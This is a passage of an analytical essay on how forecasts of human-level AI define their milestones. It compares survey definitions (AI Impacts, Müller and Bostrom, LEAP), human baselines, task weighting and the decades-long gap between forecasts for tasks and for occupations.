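# Measuring when AI reaches human-level general capability: aggregate milestones and task lists

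## What a forecast of human-level AI has to define

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do what people can do. Researchers have predicted its arrival for more than fifty years, and their dates depend heavily on how the question defines it. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 1,714 who answered a question about tasks gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The 774 who answered a question about occupations gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

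AI Impacts calls the event in the tasks question high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the event in the occupations question full automation of labor (FAOL). The two events seem nearly the same, because an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks. The respondents came from one pool and received their questions at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the sixty-nine-year gap. Most of the gap must come from the questions themselves or from what respondents thought of when reading them.

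### Milestones, aggregates and lists

A milestone is an event that a forecaster can give a date or a probability. For anyone to learn from the forecast later, people must be able to tell whether the event has happened. Some milestones are easy to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the forecast already looks far too cautious.

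Other milestones cannot be checked this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected predictions for 2025 and reviewed them a year later. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and it is not obvious what observation would show whether it was right, even in 2030.

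These examples differ largely because they use two kinds of measure. An aggregate milestone sets a threshold for a whole domain of work or ability without naming the items in it. "Every task" is one, and so is the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A task list names specific tasks. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an early one in 1970, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, when he predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". AI Impacts' 2023 survey listed 39 tasks, including folding laundry, wiring a new house and building a payment website from scratch. A forecaster can date each task separately, as AI Impacts did, or require one system to do them all, which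 makes the list a joint test of general ability.

An aggregate milestone is as broad as what most people mean by human-level AI, but it is hard to check. Confirming that AI matches humans on "every task" would require a list of all tasks, and a single exception would make the claim false. If the milestone is "most tasks", someone has to choose the full set of tasks from which that share is calculated.

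A list is much easier to check, since observers can mostly agree on whether a machine folded the laundry. But a machine may be able to do a listed task and little else. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) points out that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.

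### Which humans, and what counts as possible

Phrases such as "outperform humans" do not specify which humans. The human baseline is the person or group the machine is compared with, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. The survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used "a typical human" as its baseline, and one expert objected that they could not say what a typical human is.

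In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to be more exact. They would give people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, and the people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's score in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory or reasoning, would be the percentage of that sample it beats. A system above the median in all ten could reasonably be called human-level, but so could one at the 99th percentile in all ten, and the two might arrive years apart.

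Most published comparisons are looser than this. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70% and strong models had reached 85–88%. These scores don't show how either the experts or the models would compare with an ordinary adult on ordinary problems.

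Romero and colleagues would rather anchor everything to the world's population. If a share *p* of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

With base *B* = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer sits at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. "Human level" is then a range on this scale. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the team prompts a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have taken each test. When the team checked the extrapolations against subgroups with known scores, the better ones came close. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check cannot cover populations that are missing from the data.

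With an aggregate milestone, the baseline also changes from task to task, because the machine is compared with surgeons at surgery and with roofers at roofing. According to MIRI's essay, probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs. A machine that beats human workers at every task is therefore much more capable than any individual human, even though people call it "human-level".

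A definition also has to separate whether someone could build a system to do a task (feasibility) from whether people use such a system (adoption). AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the 39 tasks, it counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it done in under a year, should it choose to. It also told respondents to set aside work where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service.

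Defining the milestone by feasibility rather than adoption keeps law, habit and investment decisions out of a question about technology. But feasibility may leave no record, whereas adoption shows up in employment figures and company accounts. If no laboratory builds a roofing robot, whoever judges the forecast has to decide whether one could have. Respondents may also confuse the two. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people who answered the occupations question gave dates for adoption despite the instruction.

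### From the imitation game to the first surveys

The problem of definition is as old as the field. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Turing declined to answer the original question by studying how people use the words, since that would make the answer a matter for a Gallup poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

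In the simpler version that became famous as the Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and has to tell them apart. Both versions replace a question that people cannot settle with an outcome they can observe, and later milestones do the same. Critics have long objected to the outcome the Turing test uses. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, lists the standard complaints: the test is too behavioral, too dependent on language and not grounded in the physical world. He adds that the same critics, paradoxically, tend to call for even more demanding tests.

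In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", published in the same anniversary volume of *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the central passage. Nilsson took a sample of job titles from an American job bank, including dishwasher, paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counselor, and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of such jobs that machines can do acceptably. He expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

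The employment test combines the two kinds of measure. Its goal is an aggregate, paid work in general, and its method is a list. It also has a weakness of each, because somebody has to choose the list, and a plain fraction gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Nilsson did anticipate the question of adoption. Many present jobs will vanish for reasons other than automation, as making buggy whips did, so he proposed testing whether machines could automate a job, regardless of whether anyone has automated it.

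Expert surveys had started earlier. Müller and Bostrom collected the main ones before their own:

| Poll | Respondents | Event | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Computing with intelligence "at adult human level" | 17% chose 20 years, 19% chose 50, 25% chose more than 50 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 participants | Machines that simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% chose more than 50 years, 41% chose never |
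| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2009 | 21 participants at a conference on general AI | Three milestones: a third-grade exam, the Turing test, Nobel-level research | Even odds by 2030, 2040 and 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference participants | "Human-level machine intelligence" | Median of 2050 for even odds |

The four polls surveyed small groups, mostly people who happened to be at a particular meeting. The dates they gave are only of historical interest, but their wording is more instructive. Only the 2009 poll used a list. Leading language models can already do one item on it, passing a third-grade exam, since Romero and colleagues report that by late 2024 they scored above 80% on some graduate-level and professional exams. It is much harder to say what would show that a machine simulates "every other aspect" of human intelligence.

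### Why surveys wrote their own definitions

Asking when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive leaves a forecast ambiguous, because the term has several meanings. Burnell and colleagues trace it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, which emphasized self-understanding and learning to solve problems unknown when the system was built. OpenAI's charter defined it in terms of economically valuable work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions also dropped the physical world once it became clear that robots were bad at tasks involving doorknobs and laundry.

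Some of these meanings concern generality, which is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, including tasks it was not prepared for. Others concern how well it performs. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that the two are independent. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model was AGI or close to it, people could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about the claim.

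In 2012, Müller and Bostrom worried that terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would tie their questionnaire to particular camps and skew the answers. "Human-level intelligence" was elusive and also provoked resistance. They therefore coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it by behavior, as a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later wished they had explained "most", which could refer to most of the professions that exist or to the professions in which most people work.

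The new term soon took on other meanings. AI Impacts kept the name but raised the threshold to doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The AI Futures Project uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which covers only cognitive tasks and has no cost condition. Three HLMI dates may therefore be forecasts of three different events.

### Whether the measure fits the thing

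A written definition of human-level AI can still be a poor one if its test lacks what psychologists call construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that the issue arises whenever a test stands for an attribute that nobody can measure directly. Reasoning is such an attribute, unlike length, which can be measured with a ruler.

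In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A weakness in any part undermines the conclusion drawn from the score. For example, an exam that forbids calculators will use convenient numbers, so a good score will not predict how well a model handles awkward ones. The team and 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

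*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that few if any benchmarks have been validated. This limits the value of checking one benchmark against another, because the second may be as faulty as the first. Using human exams to test AI carries a different risk. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that exam designers assume the test-taker shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, but a machine that passes may not be able to do them.

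A task list is a test in this sense, and general capability is the construct it is meant to measure. An aggregate milestone comes closer to naming general capability itself but doesn't include a test for it. Anyone using the forecasts therefore faces two questions.

Aggregate milestones and task lists may not measure the same event. If they did, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, should be forecast to arrive no earlier than the hardest task on any list. But in the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years.

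Task lists and aggregate milestones may both fail to capture general capability. A developer can train a system for the items on a list. Even an aggregate milestone may not require general capability. AI Impacts defined HLMI in terms of "machines", in the plural, so a large enough collection of specialized ones would satisfy it even if none could learn anything outside its own job. Nilsson wanted to rule this out and argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but the fraction he proposed as a yardstick does not distinguish such systems from a collection of specialized ones.

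## Aggregate milestones: every task, most professions, or a share of paid work

An aggregate milestone has to specify how much human work a machine must be able to do, and how well. AI Impacts chose "every task" for HLMI. Other researchers set lower thresholds, such as most professions or 90% of paid tasks, and the threshold in OpenAI's charter is most economically valuable work. Forecasts for a lower threshold should be earlier, since a machine that can do everything can also do most things. The published forecasts don't follow this pattern, partly because each survey had different respondents.

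### Most human professions

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could match a typical human in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming no serious disruption to scientific work. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. The averages exclude these answers, which makes the group look somewhat more confident than it was.

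The largest group of respondents was 72 people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 for the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. People who thought the idea was confused may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but the sample was too small to show much.

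Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, suspected that the enthusiasts had skewed the forecasts toward earlier dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports a survey from January and February 2017 that used Müller and Bostrom's definition with different respondents. The median date for a 50% chance of AI meeting that definition was 2061 among 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website.

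Different groups given the same wording answered with dates more than twenty years apart. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates closer to those of Walsh's lay readers than to those of Walsh's experts.

The two surveys also differed in what came before the question. Müller and Bostrom first asked which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI. Walsh first asked people to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. The occupations came from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Judging 70 jobs first might make anyone more cautious about "most human professions". But the lay readers did the same exercise and still answered 2039, so it probably explains less of the gap than expertise does.

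### A share of paid tasks

A profession is an awkward unit because a machine can do part of one. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, give the example of a system that does half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. They therefore asked in their survey about "human tasks", meaning all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. A system had to perform a task at least as well as a typical human, and the system had to be feasible but not necessarily in use. They avoided terms like AGI.

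In the summer of 2018, 164 people from three AI conferences completed a survey. Their median forecast gave even odds that AI systems could collectively do 50% of human tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Because the same people answered all three questions, the differences in timing come from how the milestone is defined. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, so respondents apparently saw the last few tasks as about as hard to automate as all the others together.

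The forecasts above allow for a collection of narrow systems, each built for its own task. The survey also covered a single broadly capable system, for which the median forecast for 90% of tasks was 32.5 years, 7.5 years later than for narrow systems. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years, although fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves put the single system about six years later. Many respondents may have thought the last tasks would require a general system anyway. Fifteen people indicated that 99% would never happen, compared with six for 90% with narrow systems.

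Respondents also estimated the share of human tasks that AI could feasibly do. The median estimates were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028. Although 2023 has passed, the 40% forecast is hard to check because that would require a list of all human tasks and a judgment on each. The respondents had no such list, so even their 2018 figure was an impression.

A survey from late 2019 used a similar threshold with a clearer baseline. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 289 gave usable forecasts for human-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as the point when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each one. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2060.

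Zhang and colleagues compared this with the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, which used the "every task" definition. That survey's forecast date was 2058 when recalculated by the same method. They describe the forecasts as stable because the two dates do not differ significantly.

The 2019 definition is easier to satisfy than the 2016 one in every respect: it requires only 90% of tasks, the machine only has to beat the median worker, and it doesn't have to be cheaper. If researchers' views had stayed the same and they had taken the wording into account, the 2019 date should have been clearly earlier. Perhaps they had come to expect AI to take longer. When the team asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the old question again, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could be chance. Alternatively, respondents may have had a rough date for "human-level AI"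 in mind and given it regardless of the definition.

Another result fits the second explanation. Each respondent also forecast dates for a few specific achievements, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between these dates and the dates for human-level machine intelligence. With only about 36 forecasts per achievement, the survey could have missed a modest correlation. Still, if respondents arrived at a date for "90% of tasks" by thinking about individual tasks, the two sets of dates should be somewhat related.

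### The 2026 panel and its definition of AGI

The most detailed recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In that wave, 264 of the experts and superforecasters who took part had also completed the first wave in 2025.

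AGI, for this panel, is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
- Its inference cost, which is the cost of running the trained model, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

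The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It would be easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI even odds, but the date is conditional. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply by 0.8:

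P(by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(by year *t*, given that it happens before 2100)

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057, halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because each input is a median of many people's answers, and medians don't multiply exactly. But it is fairer to compare this date with the even-odds dates from other surveys.

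A second definition of AGI's arrival, in a footnote to the institute's post, is the first year in which a product on the market does better than the best humans at "the vast majority" of non-physical work. Beating the best humans is a higher bar than reaching the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks overall is a lower bar than 90% in every occupation, and the footnote doesn't mention cost. If panelists saw both versions, some may have answered a different question from the others.

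#### Forecasting what the panel will say

The panelists were forecasting a future vote. The question will resolve as yes if more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, whatever the system can actually do. Nobody can check an aggregate milestone directly, so polling a panel is a practical and easy substitute. Applying the definition literally would mean testing a system against a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, using 2025 standards that will be harder to reconstruct each year.

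The drawback is that the vote may not happen when AGI arrives. Panelists could be slow to accept that a system qualifies, or an impressive product could persuade them before it meets the definition in less visible occupations. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2050. If the date is 2050 or later, the panel will presumably have very different members by then.

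An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030, and the institute at first reported these percentages as probabilities. The blogger titotal explained why the two differ. Suppose a panelist is 60% sure that progress will be slow, and sure that everyone will recognize it if it is. The most likely share of votes for "slow" is then 100%, so 60% would be a strange forecast. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each kind of progress, and adding separate questions that can be scored.

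The AGI question avoids this confusion because it is about the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote. The answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, and the two can't be separated using the 80% figure.

#### Whether the dates are already too late

The Forecasting Research Institute has since published two more waves, and neither post gives a new date for AGI. The ninth, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from May 19 to June 10. The tenth, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from June 16 to July 7. In both, the institute asked what would follow from slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is a different aggregate milestone from the panel's AGI.

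The spring forecasts may have been too cautious. The eighth wave also asked about time horizons, meaning the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

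Other forecasts have also been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress probably also set their long-range dates too late. This doesn't mean AGI will arrive before 2050, since someone can underestimate how fast software scores will rise and still be right that some desk occupations will take decades to automate.

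### Six choices in a definition

The definitions differ in how much work they cover, which humans set the standard, whether cost matters, whether physical work counts, whether one system must do everything, and whether the system has to be on sale. The table also includes AI Impacts' HLMI and the definition in OpenAI's charter.

| Definition | Coverage | Human baseline | Cost limit | Physical work counts? | One system or many | What must be true |
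|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom; Walsh | Most human professions | Typical human | None | Yes | One | It exists |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50%, 90% or 99% of tasks people are paid to do | Typical human | None | Yes | Both versions (50%: many only) | It is feasible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median human paid to do the task | None | Yes | Many | Machines are able to do it |
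| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than workers | Yes | Many | It is feasible |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None | Yes, by default | Many | Not stated |
| LEAP, eighth wave | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times human labor | No | One | It is on sale |

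The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", a condition outside these six. A tool that doubles a lawyer's output but needs the lawyer at every step would not qualify, however good its work.

Taken literally, "a typical human" is a very low baseline for many professions, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner. Respondents presumably read it as a typical member of the profession. Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by specifying the median person paid to do the task.

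Müller and Bostrom's survey gives some idea of how much the baseline affects the date. They asked how soon after HLMI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions, which raises the standard of performance but keeps the coverage the same. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave only a 50% chance within thirty years. So if a survey replaced the typical professional with the best one, the same people could reasonably give a date a decade or two later.

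The LEAP and AI Impacts definitions look equally demanding except on cost. A system that cost three times a worker's wage would pass LEAP's test and fail AI Impacts'. Few employers would replace people with such a system, except where speed or scarce skills were worth the premium. A definition with no cost limit would count a system however much computing it needed for each task.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a product on sale, so it depends partly on a company's decision to release one. If a developer builds a system that outperforms every professional but keeps it for internal use, AGI does not yet exist by this definition. In the ninth wave, forecasters who expected early government restrictions on AI releases pointed to an actual case of a company holding back a model, Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold Mythos. A safety rule that delayed releases would also delay LEAP's AGI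 without changing what AI can do.

The difference between one system and many is less clear than it appears in the table. A company could sell dozens of specialized models behind a single interface, with software that passes each request to the right one, and customers would see one system. It is unclear whether that would count as one system under LEAP's definition, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues ruled it out only by describing a broadly capable system as a single algorithm.

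### One imagined system, tested against each definition

Imagine a single product that does 95% of desk tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional, at a tenth of the cost of human labor. It is on sale and needs no supervision, but it can't do physical work.

The product isn't HLMI, since it cannot do every task. For the surveys that set a 90% threshold, the answer depends on how much paid work is desk work. If desk tasks are a share *d* of all paid tasks, the product can do 0.95*d* of them, which reaches 90% only if *d* is at least 94.7%. The actual share must be lower, because many people are paid to cook, nurse, build and clean. The product therefore fails Zhang and colleagues' definition and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 90% and 99% versions. It passes their 50% version if desk tasks are more than about 53% of all paid tasks.

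LEAP's definition seems to suit the product best, but the product may still fail to meet it, because the definition covers *every* desk occupation and a single one can block the milestone. Suppose there are 100 desk occupations with 20 tasks each, and the product fails at 100 of the 2,000 tasks. If it fails at one task in each occupation, it scores 95% in all of them and counts as AGI. If it instead fails at ten tasks in each of ten occupations, it can do only half the work in those ten and does not count as AGI, although its average is still 95%.

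The "most human professions" milestone is harder to apply. It is unclear whether a machine that does 95% of an accountant's tasks can carry out the profession. A client might say no if the missing 5% includes taking responsibility for the accounts. Even if such a machine counts, someone has to decide whether desk professions make up most professions, and Müller and Bostrom did not specify what "most" meant.

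OpenAI's definition depends on economic value. Desk work might account for more than half of that value in a rich country but less than half in a poor one, so whether a product counts as AGI could depend on which country's figures are used.

### How to weigh the tasks

Several of these verdicts depend on a share of work, and a share requires a way of weighing tasks against each other. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if machines can do task *i* and 0 if they can't, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of the task. The share that machines can do is then

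*S* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

The weight could be 1 for every task, the hours people spend on it, or the wages they earn for it. To see how much this choice matters, suppose an economy has 100 distinct tasks, 70 of which are desk tasks, and desk work pays $40 an hour while physical work pays $20. The product from the last example can do 95% of the desk work, whether measured by tasks, hours, or wages.

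| Weight | Desk work | Physical work | Share the product can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 70 | 30 | 66.5% |
| Hours per week | 400 | 600 | 38% |
| Wages per week | $16,000 | $12,000 | 54% |

The product can do "most" work if one counts tasks or wages, but well under half if one counts hours. All three measures are valid. Weighting by hours is the natural choice for someone worried about how many people could lose their jobs, while weighting by wages comes closer to what OpenAI's charter seems to mean by economically valuable work.

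Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about unique tasks, which suggests that each task counts once, however many people do it. This is the least stable of the three weights because it depends on how finely the list is divided. If the compiler of the invented list splits each physical task into three, the 30 physical tasks become 90, and the product's share drops from 66.5% to about 42%, even though neither the product nor the economy has changed. Weighting by hours or wages avoids this problem because the pieces of a task add up to the same total.

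Wages are also an imperfect measure, because they reflect how scarce a skill is as well as how much the work matters, and they leave out unpaid work. Childcare, for example, counts when a nursery employee does it but not when a parent does. All the definitions that refer to paid or economically relevant tasks have this gap to some degree.

LEAP's definition requires a machine to pass in every occupation, so it doesn't need to weight occupations against each other, but it does need to weight the tasks within each one. Ninety percent of an architect's tasks could mean 90% of the items on a task list or 90% of the hours in a working week, and the remaining 10% might be the part that clients pay for.

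#### A set of tasks that changes

All of these weights also change as machines take over work. Suppose people are paid to do 100 tasks and machines learn to do 60 of them. Employers stop paying people for those 60, and people take up 20 new paid tasks that machines can't do. Machines can do 60% of the original tasks, but none of the 60 that people are now paid to do (the remaining 40 plus the 20 new ones). If the definition always refers to current work, the share can stay near zero while machines take over most of the economy, and AI may never reach the milestone.

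The human baseline has a similar weakness. Once machines do all the work of a certain kind, there is no median paid human to compare them with. Before then, professionals who use AI tools will often do better than those who don't, so the standard rises as AI improves.

Fixing the date solves part of the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about tasks that people were "currently" paid to do, which meant 2018, and LEAP uses 2025 performance as its standard. But a fixed list goes out of date. Walsh expects new technology to create many occupations as well as eliminate them, and a system could do 99% of the paid tasks of 2018 while people earned their living from newer ones. Müller and Bostrom's definition has no date. A respondent who answered 2040 had to decide whether the machine would be doing the professions of 2012 or those of 2040, and the answers don't show which they had in mind.

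## Why asking about tasks and asking about occupations gave dates decades apart

In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the dates given for human-level performance on tasks (HLMI) and on occupations (FAOL) were always more than sixty years apart. They should have been close, because both questions set the threshold at "every". That threshold removes the problem of weighing tasks against each other, since if machines can do all of them, the share is 100% whether one counts tasks, hours or wages.

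### The two questions and their answers

In the tasks question, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the occupations question, they defined an occupation as fully automatable once machines met the same standard, then asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. They explained in the last sentence that, for any occupation, it should be possible to build machines that "carry out the task better and more cheaply". Here "the task" means a whole occupation, which gives some idea of how broadly AI Impacts meant the word.

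| Survey | Respondents in the whole survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 | Over 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The FAOL shift was probably not due to chance, since a significance test on about half of the answers gave *p* = 0.0052. But such a large change in one year suggests that the 2022 forecast had a weak basis.

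AI Impacts made the groups that answered the two questions as similar as it could. Its *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, explains that it wrote to around 20,000 authors in 2023, that about 15% took part, and that it randomly chose which version of a question each person saw. The tasks group was more than twice as large because AI Impacts deliberately sent some questions to more people. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but random assignment should have put similar proportions of these people in both groups. Few people skipped questions they found hard, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

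Each person in the survey got only one of the two questions, so nobody said both that machines would master every task in 2047 and that they would master every occupation in 2116. The conflicting dates come from two samples of the same population.

### Why "every task" should not come first

The argument that the two forecasts conflict goes like this:

1. Every occupation is either a set of tasks or one large task.
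2. At HLMI, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. So at HLMI, machines can do all the tasks in every occupation better and more cheaply.
4. If machines can do all the tasks in an occupation better and more cheaply, they can do the occupation better and more cheaply.
5. So at HLMI, every occupation is fully automatable, which is what FAOL means.

FAOL could come before HLMI, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. It can't come after. For any year *t*, then, a consistent forecaster should have

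P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

The published forecasts break this rule by a wide margin. The combined HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, but when Adamczewski (2024) recomputed the FAOL forecast by the original method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, it reached only 20% in 2051.

Premise 4 is the easiest to deny. A hospital might own machines that are better than any surgeon at reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to relatives, and still need a surgeon to decide what to do when the scan turns out to be wrong. The obvious reply is that deciding what to do is also a task, so premise 2 already covers it. This works only if "task" is a broad enough word to include running the whole operation. AI Impacts meant it that broadly, but the respondents may not have read it that way. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable,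 and they describe the gap as a framing effect only insofar as the two questions are about the same event. (A framing effect is a difference in answers that comes from the wording of a question and not from what it asks.)

### How three answers become a date

The results of 2047 and 2116 come from answers that paired years with probabilities, so nobody had to name either year. Each respondent gave three such pairs. Half of the respondents got a fixed-probabilities version of the questions and half got a fixed-years version, and they kept the same version for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities version, people said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

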